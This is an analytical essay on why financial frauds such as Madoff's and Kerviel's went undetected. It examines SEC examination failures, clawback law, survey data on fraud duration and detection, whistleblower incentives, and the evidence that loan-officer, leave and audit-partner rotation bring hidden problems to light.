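Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, submitted versions of the most detailed complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. He titled the last one "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The hedge fund manager's letter arrived in 2003, and in 2004 SEC examiners came across the e-mails in which the investing firm's analysts had described their doubts. In October 2005 an anonymous informant reported having withdrawn over $5 million because of suspicions about Madoff's secrecy. A "concerned citizen" wrote in 2006, and again in 2008 to add that Madoff kept two sets of records.

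The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations that touched on Madoff's investment business. Its staff caught him in contradictions, asked him about some of them, and accepted answers that seemed implausible. They never verified his trading with anyone independent, though they came close several times.

| Inquiry | Independent source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds records of share ownership | Got its records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
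| First examination of 2004–05 | National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account had shown no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
| Investigation from 2006 | NASD | Learned that Madoff held no options on a chosen date, and took no further steps |
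| Investigation from 2006 | European firms that were supposedly his trading partners | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

Kotz concluded that proper follow-up would have uncovered the scheme, and Madoff thought so too. He told Kotz's office that in 2006 he expected the SEC to call DTC on the Monday morning, but nobody called. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said, in remarks quoted by the ABA Journal.

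None of these people gained from Madoff's returns, and Kotz found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection to Madoff or his family had influenced the SEC staff's work. Their failures had other causes, including inexperience. One team decided that trading data would take too long to review. Another believed it might face legal liability if it contacted funds that invested with Madoff, according to a follow-up audit by the SEC (2009). A branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and turned down the thick file he offered, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew until Madoff told one of them.

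The examiners also looked for the wrong crime. The 2004 and 2005 examinations both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker who knows a customer's large order is coming trades first and profits when the order moves the price. This was a sensible suspicion because Madoff handled other people's orders, but an examiner looking for front-running assumes the trades are real and checks only their timing.

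The SEC examiners' independence was therefore not enough in Madoff's case, and their failed check may have been worse than none, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him and some found this reassuring. Numerous private firms did basic research, without any power to demand documents, and concluded that investing with him would be unwise. Neither the examiners nor these firms were earning anything from Madoff yet, but the firms would lose their own or their clients' money if they were wrong. This fits the laboratory studies' suggestion that a good reviewer stands to lose if the result is false, though the firms probably also understood options better.

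### Investors who had doubts and stayed

The main official documents do not support the popular story that sophisticated investors suspected Madoff of front-running and stayed because they thought the crime benefited them. In his testimony, Kotz mentions front-running only as something the examiners looked for. A former investor quoted in one of the 2001 articles thought that seasoned investors knew the split-strike conversion was "not the whole story". That suggests some of them tolerated a secret, but it does not establish that they thought the secret was illegal.

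There is stronger evidence that some investors suspected fraud and kept their money in, although much of it consists of untested allegations by Irving Picard, the trustee responsible for recovering money for Madoff's victims. The Second Circuit appeals court's *In Re* (2021), better known as *Picard v. Citibank*, summarizes these allegations without deciding whether they are true.

Citi had lent money to a feeder fund, which collected investors' money and passed it on to Madoff. Picard alleged that in March 2005 an analysis by a Citi company found that Madoff's returns beat the market in a way that seemed statistically impossible. Leon Gross, a managing director at Citi who looked into the returns separately, concluded that "either the returns are not the returns or the strategy is not the strategy". When staff met Madoff in November 2006, they asked only for basic information. Yet Citi insisted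 on a contract clause that would compensate it for fraud at Madoff's firm, and rejected another deal that lacked one. If this is accurate, the clause is some of the best evidence of suspicion in either case. A cautious lender might want such protection without believing there was fraud, but the protection would also give it less reason to find out.

Picard's allegations about Legacy Capital, a company that invested only with Madoff, are more pointed. In October 2003 Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm, analyzed Madoff's trades because one of its funds had money with him. It found that the market was too small for the options he claimed to trade, that many of the prices were improbable, and that the trades had left no trace. Renaissance decided to withdraw. One of the two brothers who ran Legacy sat on the fund's oversight committee and was the only member to object, and Legacy ended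 up buying half of the fund's investment. The brothers also managed an accounting company, which studied Madoff's trades and found them "statistically impossible". According to Picard, they withheld Legacy's account statements from the accounting company's other employees, contrary to its usual practice. If so, that would be the kind of deliberate step the Supreme Court's test requires.

Madoff's clients are weak evidence that benefiting from an anomaly keeps people from questioning it. Firms that were not yet earning his returns looked at the warning signs and stayed away, while firms that were earning them stayed in, as motivated reasoning predicts. But anyone who found Madoff unconvincing would never have become a client, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Renaissance is also a counterexample, since it was already benefiting when it investigated and left.

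Concealment is enough to explain why ordinary investors trusted Madoff. They received professional-looking statements that they had no practical way to check, and the regulator had apparently found nothing wrong. Concealment is a much weaker excuse for a large bank with its own options analysts. No single explanation covers everyone who trusted him, and the documents rarely show whether a client talked themselves into believing him or never thought about it.

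Withdrawals ended the scheme during the financial crisis of 2008, when worried clients asked for more money than new investors were putting in. Madoff confessed to his two sons, who worked at his firm, and they reported him to the authorities, who arrested him on December 11. So two people who had gained from the business did turn him in, but only after he confessed to them and when the fraud was about to collapse anyway. The anonymous informant of 2005 is a better example of a beneficiary who spoke up in time, if the story of the $5 million was true. Renaissance's doubts may also have reached the SEC, but only by chance, since its e-mails closely resemble ones that examiners happened to find in 2004.

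### Who has to give the money back

Some of Madoff's clients had withdrawn more than they deposited, while others had lost most of their savings. Picard collects from the first group to pay the second. He ignores the balances on the old statements and counts only the cash each client put in and took out, a method the Second Circuit approved in 2011.

Suppose two clients each deposited $1 million, and in the two years before the collapse one withdrew $1.6 million and the other $400,000. The first has to return the extra $600,000, even if innocent, because it was other people's money. The second can claim $600,000. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Picard argued that he could also recover principal from a client who had not acted in good faith. That would mean the other $1 million from the first client or the $400,000 from the second.

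Judge Jed Rakoff heard many of these disputes in the federal district court in New York. He ruled in 2011, in a case against the owners of the New York Mets baseball team, and again in 2014 that a client lacked good faith only if it had been willfully blind. He thought it unfair and unworkable to expect investors to investigate their brokers. In the Mets case he complained that too many of the supposed bombshells had "proved to be nothing but bombast", but he left the question of good faith to a jury (the ruling is in Justia's *Irving H. Picard v. Saul B. Katz et al*). A bankruptcy court applied his standard and dismissed Picard's case against Citi and his attempt to recover Legacy's principal. It let him pursue Legacy's fictitious profits, and Legacy returned $79 million.

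The Second Circuit overturned those dismissals on August 30, 2021. It held that a client can lack good faith through inquiry notice, which is easier to prove than willful blindness. A court must first ask what the client actually knew, then whether those facts would have led a reasonable person in the client's position to investigate, and finally whether a diligent investigation would have uncovered the fraud. The client has to raise good faith as a defense, partly because it is the best source on what it knew.

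People who withdrew money from Madoff therefore had a duty to investigate him only if they already knew something suspicious. The court stressed that this is not a negligence standard, because it does not count facts that a client should have known but didn't. But it covers far more behavior than willful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Someone who sees a serious warning sign and does nothing may still have to return the money.

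The court did not decide whether Citi or Legacy had acted in good faith, and Picard (2026), in *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report*, still listed the Citi case among his active lawsuits. By the end of March 2026 he had recovered about $15.4 billion, and customers whose claims he had not yet paid in full had received about 73% of what they were owed. In September 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court ruled that Square One Fund must return the $6.41 million it had received from Madoff in the final two years, plus interest. Liquidators of feeder funds in the British Virgin Islands have also sued to recover money, but Zigterman (2025), in *2nd Circ. Nixes Madoff Feeder Fund Clawback Suits*, reported that the Second Circuit said in August 2025 that about 300 of their suits should be dismissed.

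The 2021 rule creates mixed incentives to ask questions. It makes ignoring a known warning sign expensive, which should help when a bank's analysts have already raised the alarm. But a client who never analyzes the returns may never learn anything suspicious, and so has a better chance of keeping the principal. A client who analyzes them, becomes suspicious and quietly withdraws could be worse off, because the withdrawal came after the warning. Judge Steven Menashi, who agreed with the decision, found it odd that Citi could lose the repayment of a loan and Legacy the return of its own principal. He attributed the problem to a legal presumption, unchallenged by either company, that every payment from a Ponzi scheme is fraudulent.

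## How long frauds last and what brings them to light

Leeson hid his losses for more than two and a half years, and Madoff sent out false statements for at least sixteen. Most frauds that come to light end sooner. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. The median case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, and only 5% lasted longer than five years.

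Most of these cases are poor examples of favorable anomalies, because the employer was losing money from the start. About 90% involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and a manager has good reason to want to know if a clerk is stealing from the till. Financial statement fraud is closer to what happened at Barings. Someone falsifies the organization's accounts, often to make its finances look better, and shareholders and managers with bonuses can gain for as long as the fraud lasts. It occurred in 6% of the cases and had a median duration of 24 months, the longest of any type.

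### Does shared benefit make frauds last longer?

The 24 months would make sense if beneficiaries were slow to question good results. But senior people commit much of this fraud, and they may be hard to catch for other reasons. Financial statement fraud featured in 20% of cases where the culprit worked in upper management, compared with 3% in operations and 2% in customer service. Across all types of fraud, schemes lasted longer when senior people committed them: a median of 23 months for owners and executives, 14 for managers and 8 for other employees. Separating the two explanations would require comparing executives who falsified accounts with executives who only stole, and ACFE does not publish that comparison.

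An executive can tell a subordinate to skip a check, or decide who does the checking, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the long durations. Investigators named overridden controls as the main weakness about equally often at every rank, in 20% of cases involving employees, 19% involving managers and 20% involving owners and executives. Rank may still matter, because an owner who never sets up any controls has nothing to override. In another 20% of the cases involving owners and executives, investigators mainly blamed a "poor tone at the top", which was not among the three most common weaknesses at lower ranks.

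Fear of senior people could also prolong a fraud. Even after an investigation, organizations fired only 52% of culprits who were owners or executives, compared with 75% of those who were employees. They left 12% of the owners and executives unpunished, compared with 2% of the employees. Owners are difficult to fire, but people unwilling to act on a proven fraud by their boss are probably also unwilling to look into a suspected one.

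Some frauds last a long time although only the culprit gains. False expense claims went on for a median of 18 months, and an employer gains nothing by paying for an invented hotel stay. These frauds cost a median of only $1,900 a month, so limited attention is enough to explain why they lasted. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more took part. If sharing the proceeds reliably kept people quiet, frauds by larger groups should have lasted longer, although each extra member is also someone who might talk. Accomplices also differ from beneficiaries such as the Barings managers, who may have believed the profits were real.

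The survey is only weak evidence that shared benefit prolongs fraud, because rank explains the same pattern about equally well.

### Tips expose more frauds than audits

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. External audit exposed 2%, less than the 4% discovered by accident. The pattern seems stable, since ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) again gives 43% for tips, and gives 3% for external audit. In the 2024 survey, 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers, 11% from vendors, and 1% from shareholders and owners.

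About 83% of the victim organizations had an external audit of their accounts, so external auditors were the first to expose roughly one in 40 of the frauds at organizations they audited. By the same rough calculation, internal auditors exposed nearly one in five of the frauds at organizations that had an internal audit department. The lower rate doesn't show that external auditors are incompetent, because they check whether the accounts as a whole are accurate, and the median loss of $104,000 is too small to affect the accounts of a large company. They also tend to arrive late, so a tip in March may expose a fraud that they might have found in December.

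The durations fit this explanation. Frauds exposed by external auditors had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 for tips, 8 for account reconciliation (matching an organization's records against another source, such as a bank statement) and 7 for automated transaction monitoring. ACFE also gives two conflicting sets of median losses by detection method. For frauds that the police brought to the organization's attention, the median loss is $890,000 in one set and $500,000 in the other. The second set covers only 1,044 cases, and ACFE doesn't explain the difference, so it seems best to use neither.

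A tip helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or similar channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32% of these reports). That is reasonable when a colleague is stealing from the company, but when the fraud makes the department look good, the supervisor may be its main beneficiary and may not act on the tip. A hotline run by someone outside the department avoids this problem. The 2024 edition reports that organizations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely as others to detect a fraud through a tip.

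### Which organizations catch frauds sooner

ACFE also compares how long frauds lasted at organizations with and without a given control. The table lists some of these comparisons.

| Control | Organizations that had it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 71% | 10 months | 18 months |
| Active monitoring of data | 49% | 9 months | 16 months |
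| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | 8 months | 12 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline | 73% | 12 months | 17 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | 12 months | 18 months |
| External audit of the accounts | 83% | 12 months | 15 months |

Surprise audits have the largest proportional difference. They may work because a fraudster who knows when the auditors are coming can hide evidence beforehand. An organization can also schedule them without waiting for something to look wrong, which makes them useful against frauds that produce good results.

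But the controls themselves may not cause the differences in the table. Frauds were also a third shorter at organizations with a code of conduct, the same proportion as for rotation, even though a code doesn't inspect anything. A code might encourage a few people to report what they see, but more likely, organizations without one are badly run in several ways at once. Size also affects the comparison. Among organizations with fewer than 100 employees, 16% used surprise audits and 8% used rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 52% and 32% of larger ones. The median fraud in banking and financial services lasted only 8 months, so any control that banks particularly favor will look effective, even if it does nothing.

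The comparison can also make a good control look bad. Suppose an organization has five frauds. It finds three of them, after 4, 6 and 8 months, and misses the other two, so the median duration of its known frauds is 6 months. A new control then exposes the other two after 30 months each. The median rises to 8 months, which makes the organization's frauds appear to last longer even though it has got better at catching them.

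One of ACFE's claims about tips seems to be a mistake. It states that employees whose organizations gave them fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of all the victim organizations trained their employees, so trained employees would have provided about two thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, the rate of successful tips was only about

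(0.71 / 0.67) / (0.29 / 0.33) ≈ 1.2

times as high with training as without.

The cases are not a random sample. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, which probably makes the typical fraud look bigger and longer than it is. Investigators also had to have finished the case and be reasonably sure who did it. The 2024 edition says that some of its findings probably reflect which organizations hire fraud examiners rather than where fraud is most common. The survey is still good evidence that many frauds come to light because somebody speaks up, and that organizations with active checks tend to find frauds sooner. But it can't establish how much any one check contributes. Measuring the effect of rotation would require a comparison in which organizations had not chosen for themselves whether to use it.

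### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

The largest gap in the survey is undetected fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimated how common it is at large US companies by studying what happened to Arthur Andersen's clients after the firm collapsed. They looked at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so these companies could not have changed their behavior in advance.

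Let *A* stand for Andersen's former clients and *N* for the other companies. In each group, the share of companies with an exposed fraud equals the share that committed fraud times the chance of getting caught. Dividing one group by the other gives

Pr(*F* and caught | *N*) / Pr(*F* and caught | *A*) = [Pr(*F* | *N*) / Pr(*F* | *A*)] × [Pr(caught | *F*, *N*) / Pr(caught | *F*, *A*)].

Anyone can observe the left side. Dyck and colleagues assume that both groups committed fraud equally often, so the first bracket equals 1, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so Pr(caught | *F*, *A*) equals 1. The right side then reduces to Pr(caught | *F*, *N*), the chance that ordinary scrutiny catches a fraud.

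The published ratios imply that auditors exposed frauds at 7 of the 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives 0.29. For restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, the implied counts are 51 (14.4%) and 117 (4.9%), and the same division gives 0.34. Combining the two ratios gives the best estimate of one in three.

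It is easy to work out what happens if the assumptions are wrong. If Andersen's clients committed fraud *k* times as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed only a share *s* of their frauds, then

true chance of detection = observed ratio × *k* × *s*.

If the scrutiny exposed only three quarters of the frauds, the true chance of detection would be 25% rather than one third. If it exposed all of them, but Andersen's clients were one and a half times as likely to cheat as other companies, the chance would be 50%.

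There is fairly good evidence that *k* was close to 1. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any. They also repeated the main comparison for frauds exposed between 2004 and 2006, when the extra suspicion should have faded. If Andersen's clients or their industries were simply more dishonest, the clients should still have stood out. The ratio was 0.98 for enforcement actions by the US securities regulator, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for securities fraud in general, and none differed significantly from 1.

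The estimate based on frauds that auditors exposed is fragile, however, because it depends on only 21 cases. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, where Andersen had an unusually large share of the business, the estimate rose from 0.29 to 0.59, while the one based on restatements rose only from 0.34 to 0.36. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the 168 restatements, and a restatement is not necessarily a fraud, even though Dyck and colleagues excluded clerical errors. A new auditor also has a reason to correct doubtful figures that the old auditor would have let pass, since the old one will get the blame. If that happened often, the method would understate how many real frauds people normally catch.

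Another problem works in the opposite direction. Scrutiny increased everywhere after the Enron scandal, including at the other 2,404 companies, so their frauds were probably more likely to come to light than in calmer years. That would make the estimate of normal detection too high. One in three is a reasonable central estimate, but the real uncertainty is wider than the published confidence interval.

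In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the estimated 0.33 to account for undetected fraud raises the figure to about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

These frauds resemble the Barings case more than most of ACFE's do, because misleading accounts can flatter a company's results. Executives and shareholders may gain while the misstatements last, and the auditor keeps a client. At Andersen's former clients, such misstatements came to light about three times as often after the arrival of people who had no stake in the old figures and would look foolish if they missed something. But the new auditors arrived at the same time as suspicious journalists and investors, and the study can't establish which of them mattered most. Nor were all the auditors new to their clients,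 since Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same partner when they changed audit firms.

### Who speaks up, and what it costs them

An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), identified who first exposed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and were left with 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find the person or organization that set off the scandal. This was often not the person who became famous for it. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

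Outsiders or individual employees exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, the SEC 7% and shareholders 3%. Banks and other lenders exposed none.

Shareholders gained from these companies' inflated share prices, and banks earned fees and interest from them. Short sellers, who gained only from bad news, exposed nearly five times as many frauds as shareholders did. This is consistent with people scrutinizing something less when they benefit from it, but there are other explanations. A small shareholder who spends months investigating a company does all the work and shares the benefit with every other shareholder. Banks may have felt bound to keep their clients' secrets, or quietly turned away companies they distrusted. The figure for short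 sellers is also uncertain, because they rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them with exposing a fraud if bets against the company had risen unusually high in the three months before the news broke, and some of those investors may only have heard a rumor.

Access to information seems to matter too. Employees see a lot of what goes on by doing their jobs, while outsiders have to search for it. In a statistical model of the 152 cases, people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. The difference disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because a big enough scandal is worth an outsider's effort. Under the same weighting, the media's share of frauds exposed rose to almost a quarter. Journalists are therefore unlikely to help much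 with an ordinary fraud at a little-known company.

The best evidence that money encourages people to report fraud comes from healthcare. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for a large share of American healthcare, so healthcare workers are more likely than most to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. These percentages correspond to about 9 of 22 cases and 18 of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but the healthcare sample is small.

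Dyck and colleagues considered several other explanations. Rewards might attract false accusations, but lawsuits against healthcare companies were less likely to look frivolous than those against other companies. Heavy regulation might make healthcare workers more alert to wrongdoing, or healthcare organizations might have fewer layers of management between ordinary staff and executives. Accounting for these factors did not eliminate the difference. Something else about healthcare could still be responsible, but a reward worth millions is a plausible motive. In the three reward cases that had settled, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

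Most employers offer far smaller rewards. ACFE's survey does not give the size of the rewards in its cases. Organizations that offered them had shorter frauds but only slightly lower median losses ($100,000, compared with $108,000). The survey is therefore weak evidence on whether a modest reward would persuade someone to report a fraud that funds their own bonus.

Speaking up can badly damage an employee's career. Of the employees who revealed their names, 82% alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. More than a third of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protections Congress introduced in 2002 made employees more willing to come forward, though their data end in 2004.

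Auditors also have reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed. The client usually ended the relationship. Exposing a fraud did not significantly help auditors win new clients, so a company that picks and pays its own auditor gives it a financial reason not to find fraud.

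The remaining 64 frauds, about 30% of the total, came to light from inside the company without a whistleblower. In the vast majority of these cases, the company had changed its managers or had a financial crisis that forced it to restructure. New managers are better placed to expose a fraud than the people they replace because they did not choose the old figures, need to understand the business quickly, and can blame any losses on their predecessors. But a company often replaces its managers because it is already in trouble, and the study does not separate the effect of new managers from that of the trouble.

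## Rotation and compulsory leave as tests of someone's work

In rotation, an organization either moves people between posts on a timetable or makes them take leave while someone else does their work. This brings in a newcomer whether or not anything looks wrong, unlike a change of managers in a crisis.

Rotation can expose a fault in two ways. A successor has little reason to defend the old figures. And someone who expects a successor may report bad news first, since admitting a problem usually does less damage than having someone else find it. The second effect is easy to overlook. If a banker reports a bad loan a month before handing it over, the admission looks routine, and nobody attributes it to the rotation.

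### Loan officers with a three-year limit

The best evidence for the second effect comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008 working paper; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), which studied the Argentine business of a multinational bank. The bank recommended that a loan officer deal with the same company for no more than three years. Officers proposed how much to lend and gave each company a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for companies in default or foreclosure. They had a reason to be generous, because their bonuses tended to grow with the revenue from their borrowers and a poor rating suggested that they had lent badly.

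The study covers 100 officers and 1,248 companies, with the main analysis running from December 1997 to December 2001. It is unusually informative for two reasons. First, the date of an expected rotation depended on when the officer had taken on the company, not on how the company was doing. Second, most of the companies borrowed from several banks, and a public register recorded each bank's rating. If a company got into difficulty, all of its banks should have marked it down, so a change in only the studied bank's rating was more likely due to the officer.

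At the end of an officer's first year with a company, the ratings helped predict default. After allowing for other banks' ratings, a company rated 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than a company rated 1. This difference had disappeared by the end of the second year, but it was 28 points by the end of the third, when rotation was close. Ratings also became harsher on average during the third year, so officers were mainly correcting flattering ones.

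The ratings got worse before they got better, whereas they should have improved steadily if officers had simply been getting to know their borrowers. The bank's second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral, showed no such pattern, so the companies had not become easier to judge. Only 58% of the relationships that reached 34 months ended in the next three months, and the officers who stayed had improved their ratings just as much as those who left, so the prospect of a successor was enough to motivate them.

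Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that officers had been withholding bad news and disclosed it when rotation approached. They point out that officers had to keep collecting facts for the computer rating, so the officers probably had the information all along. This is evidence against laziness, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. An officer with the same facts might believe a struggling borrower's excuses in the second year and doubt them in the third, when a successor is about to read the file. That would fit Kunda's point about people who expect to justify their judgments, and rotation would make the bank's ratings more accurate under either explanation.

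### Why officers admitted problems that hurt their careers

An officer who honestly downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. But if a successor made the downgrade, the damage to the first officer was two to four times as great according to one part of the working paper, and four to five times as great according to another. Successors who downgraded a company in their first six months did not suffer for it. Officers seem to have understood these incentives, since downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before an expected rotation as in the six months after.

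A simplified version of the study's model, with invented figures, illustrates the choice. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. Admitting to a bad loan suggests poor judgment but some alertness, and the bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled becomes

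(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43.

If officers never report bad loans and nobody replaces them, silence tells the bank nothing. The estimate stays at 0.5, so it pays to keep quiet. Now suppose that a successor is about to arrive who will notice half of all bad loans, and that the bank expects officers to report the ones they know about. If the successor exposes the loan, the bank infers that the officer lent badly and also missed the problem, and the estimate falls to

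(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If the successor also misses the problem, the estimate rises to about 0.62. Staying silent now yields 0.35 on average, worse than the 0.43 from admitting the problem.

Officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as rotation approached. Their reputations were probably settled, so they had less to lose. The threat of a successor may therefore have little effect on senior people, whose frauds tend to last longest.

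The study covers one bank, and its measurements around rotation come only from relationships that lasted at least 33 months. It can't show how officers would have behaved without a rotation rule, or whether a two-year limit would have been better than three. The improvement was temporary, and the bank lent on overly favorable ratings for much of each relationship.

### A trader who would not take leave

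Jérôme Kerviel's managers at the French bank Société Générale let him put off his leave. He reported earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his total for the year before and 59% of his desk's earnings. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from a strategy that began in July. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, that strategy had earned about €3 million. No manager examined this favorable anomaly in detail.

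Kerviel was secretly betting on share indexes, with positions that reached €30 billion in 2007. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the risk, then replaced them with new ones before anyone confirmed them. The inspectors counted 947 such trades. By the end of the year he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion, but a new bet in January 2008 lost €6.4 billion, leaving the bank with a net loss of €4.9 billion.

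The head of the trading group, two levels above Kerviel, formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times, in February and November 2007 and in two annual appraisals. Each time the manager accepted his explanation, which was often his father's death. Kerviel told police that he had taken four days off in 2007 and that this alone should have alerted his superiors. Balmer's *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades* quotes transcripts in which he said that a trader who takes no holiday "does not want to leave his book to someone else".

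Kerviel got a new direct manager, but the handover was poor. The old one resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody supervised the desk closely. Kerviel approved the March earnings of his own main account. By the time the new manager started in April, the hidden position had reached about €5.5 billion. The new manager had no stake in the earlier figures, but had never managed traders and did not regularly check the database of each day's trades. The inspectors thought regular checks would have revealed the fraud.

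Other departments noticed many problems with Kerviel's trades. The inspectors found 74 alerts between mid-2006 and January 2008, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. Staff mostly followed their procedures, which required them to resolve discrepancies but didn't require them to check whether the explanations were true. In June 2007, accounting staff found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. They asked another department, accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong trading partner, and did not tell their superiors. The market risk team blamed its 25 alerts on recurring problems with recording trades. Kerviel supported his answers with seven forged e-mails.

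His usual method failed in January 2008 because the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed had a copy of his trades that he couldn't change. Risk staff had noticed an enormous exposure to a small broker and asked him about it. One of them later admitted not understanding his answer. He deleted the trades, and the risk staff closed the alert. But the accountants had received their data the day before the deletion, and they kept asking questions. On January 18 the matter reached managers in his division, who decided to call the bank he had by then named as his real trading partner. The call revealed that the trades were fictitious.

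*'Rogue trader' breaks his silence and insists his bosses knew* (Lichfield, 2008) reports Kerviel's claim that his bosses "closed their eyes" as long as he made money. The inspectors found that his superiors had not known the size of his positions or how he hid them. Both sides had an interest in their own version. Benefit may help explain why managers did not look into his earnings, but it poorly explains why the control staff didn't, since they had much less to gain. According to Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), a committee of independent directors blamed the way the bank had split its checks among several units without combining the results.

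### Two consecutive weeks away

US bank regulators had recommended compulsory leave more than a decade earlier, after other illegal trading losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), still in force with a small revision in October 2025, advises banks to keep people in sensitive jobs away from their work for at least two consecutive weeks, on the grounds that most frauds and embezzlements need the constant presence of the person responsible. The guidance gives no data for this claim, but the claim fits Kerviel's scheme, which required him to keep replacing false trades.

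Compulsory leave tests someone's work only if someone else does that work during the absence. The bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out their instructions. The rule about instructions would have mattered in Kerviel's case, because an assistant entered almost 15% of his fictitious trades, whether or not the assistant understood what they were for. The absence must also be long enough for pending transactions to clear. Kerviel favored trades that started well in the future, which nobody confirmed until a few days before they started, so some of them could have gone unconfirmed throughout a two-week holiday. A stand-in would have had to examine his positions as well as keep the desk running.

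The guidance allows exceptions, but it asks managers to document them and tell the internal auditors. Someone outside Kerviel's department would then have seen his excuses.

Reluctance to take leave is weak evidence of fraud by itself. After the scandal, Société Générale's inspectors searched its trading businesses for people who shared Kerviel's warning signs, including few absences and abnormal growth in profits. They examined 315 people and found nobody else using his methods. A bank that waits for suspicion before insisting on leave will mostly inconvenience honest staff, and its managers will be tempted to make exceptions for the most profitable employees. It is easier to require everyone to take leave.

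### Changing audit partners and audit firms

An audit partner who approved a company's accounts last year has a reason to approve the same accounting treatment this year. Several countries, including the United States, therefore require audit firms to replace the partner in charge periodically, though the company may keep the same firm.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied this rule in China, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* They had data on companies' profits before and after the audit, so they could see when an audit had led to a correction. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts. Corrections were more common in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first. The increase in the last year resembles the loan officers' behavior, and the increase in the first year suggests that a newcomer catches things the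 old partner let pass. More corrections could also mean that the draft accounts were worse. A company might test what a new partner will accept, but it has no obvious reason to do so with one who is about to leave.

The evidence on changing the whole audit firm is less encouraging. Italy has long limited audit firms to nine years with a listed client, in three terms of three years. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the quality of Italian companies' earnings figures was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change than later. In 2016, Cameran and two other coauthors found that accounts were more cautious in an audit firm's final term, when it could not win reappointment. The two findings are compatible if outgoing firms become stricter and incoming firms struggle at first. Both teams judged quality from patterns in the accounts, a much less direct measure than the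 Chinese corrections.

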